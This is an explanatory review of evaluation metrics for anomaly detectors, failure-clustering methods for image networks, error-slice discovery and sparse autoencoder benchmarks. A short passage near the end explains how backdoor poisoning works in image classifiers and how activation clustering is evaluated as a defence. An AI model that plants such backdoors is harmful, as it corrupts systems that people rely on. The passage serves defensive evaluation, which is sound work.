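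These percentages overstate what a researcher would gain by choosing the best seed for a whole benchmark. Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series, whereas a researcher normally uses one seed for all of them and reports the average, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. Even if a random detector's AUROC were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 on each series, the best of 41 averages over 250 series would be only about 0.54. Scores are most at risk of inflation when a paper reports results on only one or a few series, or chooses a seed or setting separately for each series. Lyu recommends that researchers disclose N and prefer metrics based on the precision-recall curve.

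*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) proves which desirable properties each metric has. One is that the score must rise when a detector flags some points in an anomalous segment it had missed entirely. PA%K has this property, but ordinary point adjustment has it too, so a metric can meet a reasonable formal requirement and still reward random alarms.

### Scores that change over time

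Even with a sound metric, a detector can get a good score by tracking how much time has passed. This can happen whenever the anomaly always comes at the end of a time series, or a fault starts partway through an experiment and continues until the end.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests anomaly detectors in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions. Here the program steers a simulated spacecraft to a landing. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and from step 166 on, a fault disturbs the craft's sensors, engines or motion. The paper tests eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each.

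The AUROC usually compares scores after the fault starts with scores before it. By this measure, one detector, which looks for nearby flight paths that drift apart, averaged 0.901. Mittag and colleagues then gave it runs without any fault and labelled the steps after step 166 as abnormal anyway. Its AUROC was still 0.812, so its scores rise even during a normal flight.

Comparing scores at matched times removes the effect of timing within a run. Each faulty run was paired with a fault-free run that used the same seed, and their scores were compared over the same steps. One detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance. The best detector, PEDM, predicts the craft's next state from its current state and action and scores the error. Its AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. When a fault affects the controls, the faulty and normal runs take different paths, so the comparison still includes the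 fault's later consequences, which would also be visible to a monitor.

PEDM had a high AUROC but was slow to raise an alarm. It took an average of 272 of the 334 steps that remained after the fault began, with missed faults counted as 334. A simpler detector that tracks statistics such as averages and trends over a moving window had an AUROC of 0.839 but took only 49 steps. PEDM was slow mainly because its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal data, so a lower threshold might have made it faster but caused more false alarms. At a 95% true positive rate, the two detectors had almost equal false positive rates, 0.378 and 0.384. All these results come from one simple environment and one trained program, and Mittag and colleagues present the ranking as a demonstration of their method.

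### Choosing metrics by purpose

An evaluator can choose the metrics before seeing any results by starting from what the reader has to decide:

1. To compare how well detectors separate anomalies from normal inputs across several data sets, use AUROC. Put all available anomalies in the test set and state how many there are.
2. To compare detectors on one data set with rare anomalies, add AUPR and print the contamination rate next to it as the chance level. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) likewise reserves AUPR for rare events and AUROC for balanced data or overall discrimination.
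3. To decide whether a detector is fit for use, state the expected base rate and the number of false alarms that people can handle. Set the threshold on normal data to fit that budget, then report recall, the false positive rate on the test set and the precision at the expected base rate.
4. For time series, use VUS-PR or PA%K if the detector has to locate the whole anomaly, and the composite F-score if one alarm per event is enough. Report the detection delay in both cases.
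5. If faults always start late in a run, compare scores at matched times, or at least run the detector on fault-free data with the same labels.
6. Fix the number of runs in advance and report their average and spread. If the published score is the best of several attempts, say how many there were.

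## Scoring clusters of model failures

An anomaly detector scores one input at a time, so an evaluator can check each score against a label. A clustering method sorts all the inputs a network got wrong into groups, and the evaluator has to judge the grouping as a whole. Ideally, each group has one cause that an engineer can name and fix. A method can fail by mixing several causes in one group, splitting one cause across several groups, or losing a rare cause among more common ones.

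### How HUDD and SAFE form clusters

HUDD, the method of Fahmy and colleagues, clusters heatmaps of how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. When it divides a neuron's contribution, or relevance, among the neurons that feed it, each share is proportional to the feeding neuron's activation times the weight of the connection, counting positive weights only. Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.9 receives input from two neurons with activations 2 and 1, over connections of equal weight. The first gets a relevance of 0.6 and the second 0.3. The heatmap for one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 169 × 256 = 43,264 values. HUDD computes a heatmap for every layer and then proceeds as follows:

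1. Rescale the heatmaps so that different layers have the same range of values.
2. Run hierarchical clustering separately for each layer, with the knee rule to choose the number of clusters.
3. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters, as measured by the average distance between images in the same cluster, with larger clusters counting for more. The formula also divides by the number of clusters, so it favours layers that split into many.

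SAFE avoids two drawbacks of this procedure. According to *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which companies that buy finished networks may not have. Most neurons in a layer may also be irrelevant to a given error, and their many tiny differences add noise to the distances. SAFE works only with the failing images:

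1. Pass each image through VGG-16, a network already trained on the ImageNet photographs, and record the features it extracts. This reuse of a network trained for another task is a form of transfer learning.
2. Compress the features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Group the images with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm. An image is a core point if enough others lie within a distance ε of it. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within ε of each other, adds any other images within ε of them, and treats the rest as noise.

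SAFE sets DBSCAN's distance threshold, ε, at the knee of the curve of sorted distances between each image and its closest neighbour. It then tries several values for the required number of neighbours and keeps the one with the best silhouette score. A DBSCAN cluster grows from neighbour to neighbour, so it can be long or curved, while k-means tends to produce round clusters.

HUDD groups images by what the failing network responded to, while SAFE groups them by visual similarity as measured by a different network. Images in a SAFE cluster may therefore look alike for reasons unrelated to the failure.

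### Ninety-nine pipelines and planted causes

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, a later paper from the team behind HUDD and SAFE, tests variants of both methods. It extracts features in eleven ways: four ImageNet networks, each with and without fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand), an autoencoder and two kinds of heatmap. It combines each of these with three compression options (PCA, UMAP or none) and three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts ε to each cluster), for a total of 99 pipelines. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the images on a plane so that linked ones stay close together.

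The team ran the pipelines on failures of six networks for cars. Four process simulated images and detect gaze direction, drowsiness, head pose or an unattended child. The other two use real road images to predict the steering angle or the position of other cars. To create failures with known causes, the team took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed. The nine alterations were blur, noise, darkness, wrong scaling, a hand over the face, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses and an unfamiliar object on the back seat. Not every alteration suits every network, so the team used 29 combinations of network and alteration. They also mixed in some of each network's ordinary failures.

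The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause:

purity = (images with the most common planted cause) / (all images in the cluster)

A cluster covers a cause if at least 90% of its images have that cause, and a pipeline's coverage is the share of planted causes that its clusters cover. A cluster of 17 blurred and 3 dark images has a purity of 0.85, so it covers neither cause. The team left out clusters without any planted images because it assumed they reflect ordinary failures.

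The best pipelines used a network pretrained on ImageNet, without fine-tuning, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN. The version with VGG-16, which the team recommends, averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. The table compares it with two similar pipelines and a simpler one.

| Pipeline | Average purity | Causes covered, of 29 | Clusters | Clusters per covered cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 174 | 6.2 |
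| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 179 | 6.6 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 161 | 5.6 |
| VGG-16, no compression, k-means | 93.2% | 17 | 19 | 1.1 |

The k-means pipeline has almost the same purity as the recommended pipeline but misses 12 of the 29 causes. The recommended pipeline finds nearly all of them but produces about six clusters for each. For head pose alone, it produces 77 clusters for eight causes.

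The team estimates that the recommended pipeline saves an engineer 91% of the inspection work. The estimate compares 174 clusters with 1,990 planted images and assumes that viewing a cluster as a short animation takes no longer than viewing one image. If an engineer instead views five images per cluster, the total is up to 870 images, and the saving could be as low as 56%.

The planted causes were equally common in this first test, which is unlikely in practice. The team therefore tested the eight best pipelines on ten new sets of failures for each network, with a random number of images for each cause. For causes that made up less than the median share of 18% of a set, the recommended pipeline's coverage fell from 100% to 85% and its purity from 100% to 94%. Coverage for the k-means pipeline in the table fell from 86% to 51%. DBSCAN can label images from a rare cause as noise, and k-means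 tends to spread them over other clusters. No pipeline did well on causes that made up less than 5% of a set, or fewer than 25 images in a set of 500.

The choice of planted causes also affected which features looked best. Blur and darkness change a whole image, and a network trained on ImageNet can detect both. A heatmap only shows which parts of the image or network influenced the answer, so two blurred faces can have very different heatmaps. Fine-tuning made the clusters worse, probably because the networks were fine-tuned on images without the planted faults and lost features that would have helped recognise those faults.

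Heatmaps did better on failures the team had not planted. For three of the simulated networks, the simulator's settings suggest likely causes, such as a head turned fully to one side or a gaze on the border between two directions. On these failures, HUDD's heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended pipeline. The recommended pipeline covered all the causes, while the heatmap pipeline covered 91%. These coverage scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the team used a looser rule, under which a cluster covers its most common cause even if that cause accounts for less than 90% of its images.

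The comparison also leaves out the original version of HUDD, which uses hierarchical clustering. The team dropped that algorithm after it had a low silhouette score on the head-pose network, so the HUDD variants among the 99 pipelines all use other clustering algorithms. The data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the experiments. But the same people designed the methods and chose the planted causes, so a test by another group with its own planted causes would be stronger evidence than a rerun.

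### Measures for a whole grouping

Suppose a network fails on 100 images, 25 for each of four causes. A program that puts every image in its own cluster has a perfect purity of 1 and perfect coverage, since every cluster contains only one cause. But an engineer still has to look at 100 images one by one, so purity and coverage mean little without the number of clusters.

Small clusters can also be pure by chance. Two images drawn at random from these four causes have an average purity of about 0.63, compared with about 0.32 for fifty images. Three quarters of the clusters from the recommended VGG-16 pipeline contained 13 images or fewer.

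The adjusted Rand index (ARI) penalises both unnecessary splits and unnecessary mergers. It looks at pairs of images. Let T be the number of all pairs, P the number of pairs in the same cluster, Q the number of pairs with the same cause, and A the number of pairs that share both. If the clusters had nothing to do with the causes, A would be PQ/T on average. The index measures how far A exceeds this value:

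ARI = (A − PQ/T) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/T)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. In the example, T is 4,950 and Q is 1,200. If a method splits each cause into five pure clusters of five images, P and A are both 200, PQ/T is 48.5, and the ARI is (200 − 48.5)/(700 − 48.5), or 0.23. The table compares this score with the scores of other groupings of the same failures.

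| Grouping | Clusters | Purity | Coverage | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image alone | 100 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Each cause split into five | 20 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.23 |
| One cluster per cause | 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |
| Causes merged in pairs | 2 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.49 |
| All images together | 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) gives a score of 0 both to putting all failures in one cluster and to giving each failure its own. But when there are four causes, it gives a higher score to merging them in pairs than to splitting each into five, and a safety engineer would usually prefer the split. The twenty pure clusters show the engineer every cause, each repeated across five clusters. With the two mixed clusters, the engineer may notice only one cause in each and leave the others unfixed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting purity, coverage and the number of clusters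 together, with the ARI as a check on splitting.

Purity, coverage and the ARI require known causes, whereas the silhouette uses only the distances between images. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* points out that most case studies have no known causes, which leaves researchers with measures like the silhouette. But the silhouette depends on the features that define the distances, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether clusters of heatmaps are better than clusters of VGG-16 features. SAFE also uses the silhouette to choose DBSCAN's settings, so a high score in its results would partly reflect that choice.

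### Error slices

HUDD and SAFE use only the failures, which can be misleading. If 30 of a network's 50 failures are images of men, the network may do worse on images of men, or most of the test images may show men. Slice discovery methods also use the model's correct answers. They look for error slices, which are coherent subsets of the data on which a model does markedly worse than on the rest.

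The dcbench benchmark tests these methods against known answers. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having 886 settings, each with a trained image classifier and labelled slices on which the classifier underperforms. Correlation slices come from celebrity faces, where a classifier might learn to associate blond hair with women. Rare slices and slices with wrong labels come from ImageNet.

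A slice discovery method ranks the test images by how likely they are to belong to the slice. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten images that really do. Yu and colleagues compared their own method, MCSD, with three earlier ones:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
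| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Even with the best method, about four or five of the top ten images are wrong on average, so an engineer may have trouble seeing what the ten have in common. Precision at 10 also measures only the top of the ranking, so a method that puts ten correct images there scores 100% even if it misses the other 190 images in the slice. Average precision measures the whole ranking, and MCSD's average precision on slices with wrong labels is only 38.4%.

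A more serious problem is that methods earn credit on the benchmark only for finding slices that someone has labelled. When Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to the full set of faces, one of the slices it found consisted of women without blond hair in photographs with a twentieth-century look. The classifier was right on 75.7% of that slice, compared with 98.2% of all the faces without blond hair. On a benchmark built from existing labels, a method could earn credit for finding this slice only if the benchmark's creators had labelled the style of the photograph.

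Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness, a measure that needs no slice labels. It links each image to its nearest neighbours and counts how many of those neighbours are also in the slice. If the images in a slice have six such neighbours on average, the slice's compactness is 6. On dcbench, manifold compactness and precision at 10 ranked the four methods in the same order for rare slices and wrong labels, but ordered Spotlight and Domino differently for correlation slices.

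MCSD looks for slices with high error and high compactness, so its top compactness scores are unsurprising. Its precision scores are better evidence, because they use labels that MCSD does not optimise for. Compactness also measures only how similar the images are, so a slice of nearly identical photographs can score highly without helping an engineer understand why the model fails on them.

### Slices that come with a description

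Some newer methods describe the images first and form slices afterwards. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a language model that accepts images to tag every image with attributes such as object colour, background clutter and sharpness. It then goes through combinations of tags and keeps those with at least ten images. In the experiments, a combination counted as an error slice if the tested model's score on it was more than 0.2 below its overall score. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices with three tags each, and for a small model that estimates body poses it found 11,357.

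All of these slices have clear descriptions, but some of the small ones probably qualify by chance, because HiBug2 examines a very large number of tag combinations. If a classifier is right on 78% of all images, there is about a 5% chance that its accuracy on a random group of ten will be more than 20 percentage points below that. An evaluator can check for this by measuring the model's accuracy on new images with the same tags.

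Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2's slices by using them to choose extra training data. The bear classifier's accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.817 with randomly chosen extra images, and to 0.839 with the same number of images from HiBug2's worst slices. For detecting objects on the road, random images raised the score from 0.651 to 0.655, and images chosen with HiBug2 raised it to 0.683. Fahmy and colleagues also retrained networks on images chosen with their clusters and report accuracy gains of up to 30.24 percentage points. Tests of this kind don't need a list of true causes, but they do need a comparison with random data, because extra training data often helps wherever it comes from. They also don't show whether an engineer would have understood the slices.

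Chen and colleagues note that slice discovery methods follow such different workflows that fair comparison is difficult, and they call for a standardised benchmark. The dcbench benchmark already existed, but its main measure requires a ranking of images, which a method that returns thousands of tag combinations does not directly produce.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, raise a different problem. Many methods use a separate language model to describe their slices, and it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the failing network's decision. CB-SLICE works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive their answer, such as a diagnosis of melanoma, from those concepts. It forms slices in three steps:

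1. Change each predicted concept in turn and select those that affect the model's wrong answers most.
2. Cluster the failures by how confident the model was about the selected concepts.
3. Describe each cluster by the concepts whose change would be most likely to move an image out of it.

CB-SLICE ranks the slices by a score to help engineers decide where to start. A slice ranks higher if the network gives its images the same wrong answer and the images lie close together, and lower if it contains very few images. Konforti and colleagues report that their method recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods. Evaluation in 2026 thus still depends largely on failures that researchers already know about. CB-SLICE works only for networks with a concept layer, which most networks in use lack.

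### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A cluster can have excellent scores and still lead an engineer to the wrong cause. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* cites a user study from the team's earlier work on SAFE, in which people correctly identified the cause from five random images per cluster. But Chen and colleagues warn that slice descriptions can confuse people who try to act on them, citing a human evaluation of slice discovery by Johnson, Cabrera, Plumb and Talwalkar (2023). One automatic description from another study, for example, read "a photo of setup by banana".

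Someone who sees five similar images will usually find a common feature, whether or not it explains the failures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates forming a hypothesis from validating it on more examples. Suppose all the images in a cluster show drivers with sunglasses. If the network fails on 20% of all images with sunglasses and 19% of those without, sunglasses are probably not the cause. A 60% failure rate on images with sunglasses would make the hypothesis much more plausible.

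This check requires finding all the relevant examples, which can be difficult. Yang, Hong and colleagues consider a classifier of toxic comments that seems to make more mistakes on texts about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Their tool, SemSlicer, instead uses a language model to classify each text as related to the topic or not. For failure clusters, an evaluator could run the same check on every cause that engineers name and report how many are confirmed on new data.

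### Poisoned training data

Clustering can also help find training data that someone has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a mark, such as a small yellow square, to some training images and gives them a false label. The network learns to assign that label to any image with the mark, and otherwise behaves normally.

Activation clustering, a defence from 2018, takes all the training items with the same label and records their activations in a late layer of the network. It compresses the activations and divides them into two clusters with k-means. The network classifies the poisoned items by the attacker's mark and the genuine ones by their content, so the two kinds should end up in different clusters. The smaller cluster is usually the suspicious one.

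K-means always produces the number of clusters the user specifies, so it will divide even a clean class in two, for instance into trucks seen from the front and trucks seen from the side. An evaluation therefore has to include clean data and count the false alarms.

Evaluators plant the mark themselves, so they know which items are poisoned. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 images with one label are poisoned, and the defence removes a cluster of 400 images that contains 240 of them. Its recall is 0.96, and its precision is 0.60 because the other 160 images it removed are genuine. Even with such high recall, the ten poisoned images that remain may be enough to keep the backdoor working. Evaluators therefore also retrain the network on the cleaned data and measure its accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of marked inputs that still receive the attacker's label.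 A fair comparison repeats this for several kinds of attack and several shares of poisoned data, including attacks designed to make the activations of poisoned items resemble those of genuine ones.

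## Scoring sparse autoencoders

Researchers judge SAEs trained on real language models by indirect measures because there are no correct answers to check them against. They started with reconstruction error and L0, and later added tests that use labelled texts, edits to the model's activations or judgments from a second language model. Some of the added tests are unreliable, and one gives better SAEs lower scores at certain settings.

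### Reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers used reconstruction error and L0 first because they need no labels, take little compute, and correspond to the two terms of the training loss. The simplest measures of reconstruction error compare the activation vectors with their reconstructions. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two, and explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture.

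A small error in the vector may still matter a great deal to the language model. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the running model and check how well it predicts the next word. Let H be the model's normal prediction loss, H_SAE its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activation vector. Then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

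If the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is 7.6/8, or 0.95. The model's loss has risen by a fifth, but the score is still close to 1, mainly because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much.

An SAE can also score well on both reconstruction and L0 when its dictionary is bad. One way this happens is feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for "pig" and one for "mammal" has to activate both on a text about pigs. If training adds the mammal direction to the "pig" latent, the "mammal" latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, but the "mammal" latent now means "mammals except pigs", and an investigator who uses it to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs.

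According to the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, newer SAE designs had better reconstruction at a given L0 but did not seem to be better at recognising concepts under difficult conditions. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction at low L0 necessary but not sufficient, and SAEBench adds seven other measures. To compare designs, they trained over 200 SAEs on the language models Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs and three dictionary sizes, and all were trained on the same data in the same order.

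### Recognising and describing concepts

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a human-labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. The evaluator averages each latent's activation over each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between French and other texts. A simple classifier then learns to recognise French from those k averages, and its accuracy on new texts is the score. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 of these tasks from five data sets, on subjects such as professions, languages and news topics. They set k to 1, 2 or 5 but concentrate on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to interpret when it has its own latent.

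SAEBench later added a second version of this test, sae-probes, with 113 data sets. This version also uses cross-validation on the training data to set the strength of the classifier's regularisation, a penalty that keeps the classifier simple. In both versions, high accuracy shows that a latent is useful for the task, but the latent may not represent the labelled concept. For example, a latent that fires on both French and Italian would perfectly separate French texts from English ones.

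Automated interpretation works in the opposite direction, from latents to concepts. The evaluator draws 1,000 latents at random from those that ever fire. For each one, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a description. In a second call, the model receives only the description and 14 new texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. Two of the texts have the strongest activations, two come from the rest of the latent's activation range, and ten are random. The automated interpretation score is the accuracy of these predictions.

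The mix of texts makes the scale misleading. If the latent does not activate on any of the ten random texts, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 10 times out of 14 and score 0.71. A score of 0.84 is less than halfway from there to a perfect score.

A separate metric measures absorption using the first letters of words. The evaluator trains a classifier on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S", and uses sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for that letter. The evaluator then measures how much of the direction comes from the main latents and how much from others. If the main latent contributes 1 unit on the word "short" and a latent for the word itself contributes 3, the absorption is 3/4. SAEBench averages this over all words the classifier gets right and reports one minus the result, so higher is better.

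In the December 2024 test version of SAEBench, the basic ReLU design had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained these SAEs, ReLU had the most absorption. They believe the original SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Evaluators should therefore report the share of dead latents alongside the absorption score.

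### Editing and removing concepts

RAVEL tests whether an edit to an SAE's latents can change one fact in a model without changing related ones. For example, the evaluator might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language:

1. Run the model on prompts about Paris and Tokyo, and encode its activations at both names with the SAE.
2. Train a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The training examples reward both changing the country and leaving the other facts alone.
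3. Decode the altered latents, put the result back into the model and let it complete sentences about Paris.

The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. Karvonen and colleagues use three attributes of cities and three of Nobel Prize winners.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned something it should ignore. The evaluator trains it to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender as well as profession. Another classifier, trained to recognise gender, identifies the N latents most relevant to gender. The evaluator sets these to zero and tests the profession classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

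SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, which means the removal recovers half of the accuracy lost to the bias.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The evaluator trains one classifier per profession, finds the N latents most relevant to, say, accountants, and sets them to zero. If the accountant classifier loses 0.20 in accuracy and the others lose 0.02 on average, the score is 0.18. A high TPP score suggests that each profession has its own latents. For both SCR and TPP, evaluators write the number of removed latents as top-N, such as top-10 or top-500.

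The unlearning test tries to remove knowledge from the model. The evaluator finds latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The model should then do worse on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, but not on those about subjects such as history. Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE and report the lowest biology score among those that preserve over 99% accuracy on the other subjects. This is a form of oracle selection, and it favours SAEs whose results vary widely between settings. Also, only one of the existing unlearning test sets was usable, because Gemma 2 2B knew too little for the others.

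### Which SAEs did best

With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were at or near the top on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than two leading designs, TopK (which keeps a fixed number of latents per input) and BatchTopK (which fixes only the average over a batch), so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have overlooked them. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage.

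Their lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test. That is plausible, but they tested only two models, so they could not rule out that the advantage is specific to Gemma.

Enlarging the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretation in all designs. It also increased absorption in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and lowered SCR for most of the others. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent for a broad concept with several for narrower ones. Removing a fixed number of latents would then remove less of the concept. But when the researchers varied the number of latents removed, most designs still got worse with size.

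No single L0 was best on every measure. Low values often helped automated interpretation, while RAVEL and TPP scores were better at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, and recommend comparing designs across a range of L0 values because many scores depend on L0. They advise against combining the measures into a single number, since the weights would be arbitrary.

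### Scoring without a language model as judge

A language model used as a judge may give different answers to the same question, and the company that runs it may change or withdraw it. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) therefore scores SAEs without a judge model. GPT-4.1 wrote its data set of 5,000 pairs of short stories on 1,000 subjects. The two stories in each pair describe opposites. In one pair about computers, for example, one story describes a machine that solves scientific problems very quickly, and the other describes a machine that cannot add two numbers.

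For each story, Gulko and colleagues average every latent's activation over the text. This gives two lists of numbers, V₁ and V₂. The contrastive score is the largest difference between them for any latent, after rescaling. The independence score is the largest difference, again for any latent, between V₁ + V₂ and its average over all story pairs. Their final formula subtracts a quarter of the SAE's sparsity term, which grows with the number of active latents:

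score = contrastive + independence − 0.25 × sparsity term

On 48 SAEs, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretation scores. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these 48 SAEs, so the correlation would probably be lower on new ones. Part of the agreement also comes from sparser SAEs tending to do better in automated interpretation.

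Taking the maximum is also risky, because a single responsive latent can determine the contrastive score for a pair of stories even if the other 65,000 are impossible to interpret. Gulko and colleagues tried averaging over latents instead, but the results agreed less with SAEBench. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, which had no published interpretation scores to compare with. They recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, with several other measures for the final evaluation.

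### The 2026 audit

Gulko and colleagues treat SAEBench's scores as the correct answers. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit that tested whether scores from SAEBench deserve this trust. He proposed that a good measure of SAE quality should have five properties:

1. It gives better SAEs higher scores wherever their true quality is known.
2. It rises as an SAE trains.
3. It gives the same SAE nearly the same score whatever the random seed.
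4. It separates different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
5. It ranks SAEs in the same order at settings that should be interchangeable, such as top-10 and top-50.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so Chanin ran three tests. He rescored finished SAEs with new seeds, compared scores with known answers on synthetic data, and tracked scores during training. The audit covers automated interpretation, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and both versions of sparse probing. It leaves out absorption, which measures one specific fault, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

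### Noise and the minimum reliable difference

SAEBench's measures are meant to be deterministic, but only for a fixed seed. Chanin scored one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, five times with different seeds. The SAE never changed, so all the variation came from the measures:

| Measure | Standard deviation | Mean | Deviation relative to the mean | Minimum reliable difference |
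|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

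The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must be before a single score for each is enough to tell them apart. If a measure has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. For a 95% test, one would normally multiply this by 1.96. But five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses 2.776, the corresponding value of the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

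minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009 and the minimum reliable difference is 0.035. If a new SAE beats an old one by 0.02 on this measure, that isn't evidence that it is better, because a change of seed could easily produce the same lead. For TPP top-50, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the average score.

Using more seeds lowers the threshold. If a researcher scores each SAE S times and compares the averages, the √2 in the formula becomes √(2/S), and the t value also falls once S is above 3. The threshold is then about 2.3 × s for three scores per SAE and 1.5 × s for five. The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which omit a factor of √2 from its own formula. With five scores per SAE, the threshold for one-latent sparse probing is about 0.013, so a lead of 0.02 would exceed it.

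The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the test on three others, including SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For a smaller Gemma SAE, the standard deviation of one-latent sparse probing was 0.004, which lowers the threshold to about 0.016. Researchers therefore need to measure s on their own SAEs to get a precise threshold. These figures exclude the variation from retraining an SAE with a new seed.

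RAVEL's cause and isolation scores both vary by nearly 0.02, but their average varies by only 0.001. If the two varied independently, their average would vary by about 0.013, so they must move in opposite directions. This is probably because when a seed leads the mask to copy more latents, more of the intended facts change, but so do more of the others. A paper that reports only the cause score can therefore show a gain that a drop in the isolation score cancels out.

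### Comparison with known answers

A measure can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, whose true directions are known. He used five designs at seven L0 values, with 4,096 latents in each SAE. He then rebuilt the tests for this data. For example, a sparse probing task might be to detect whether direction 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two directions is.

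The table shows Spearman correlations between each measure and two indicators of true quality: the mean correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones, and F1, which measures how accurately the latents fire at the right times.

| Measure | Correlation with direction match | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single directions, k = 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
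| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

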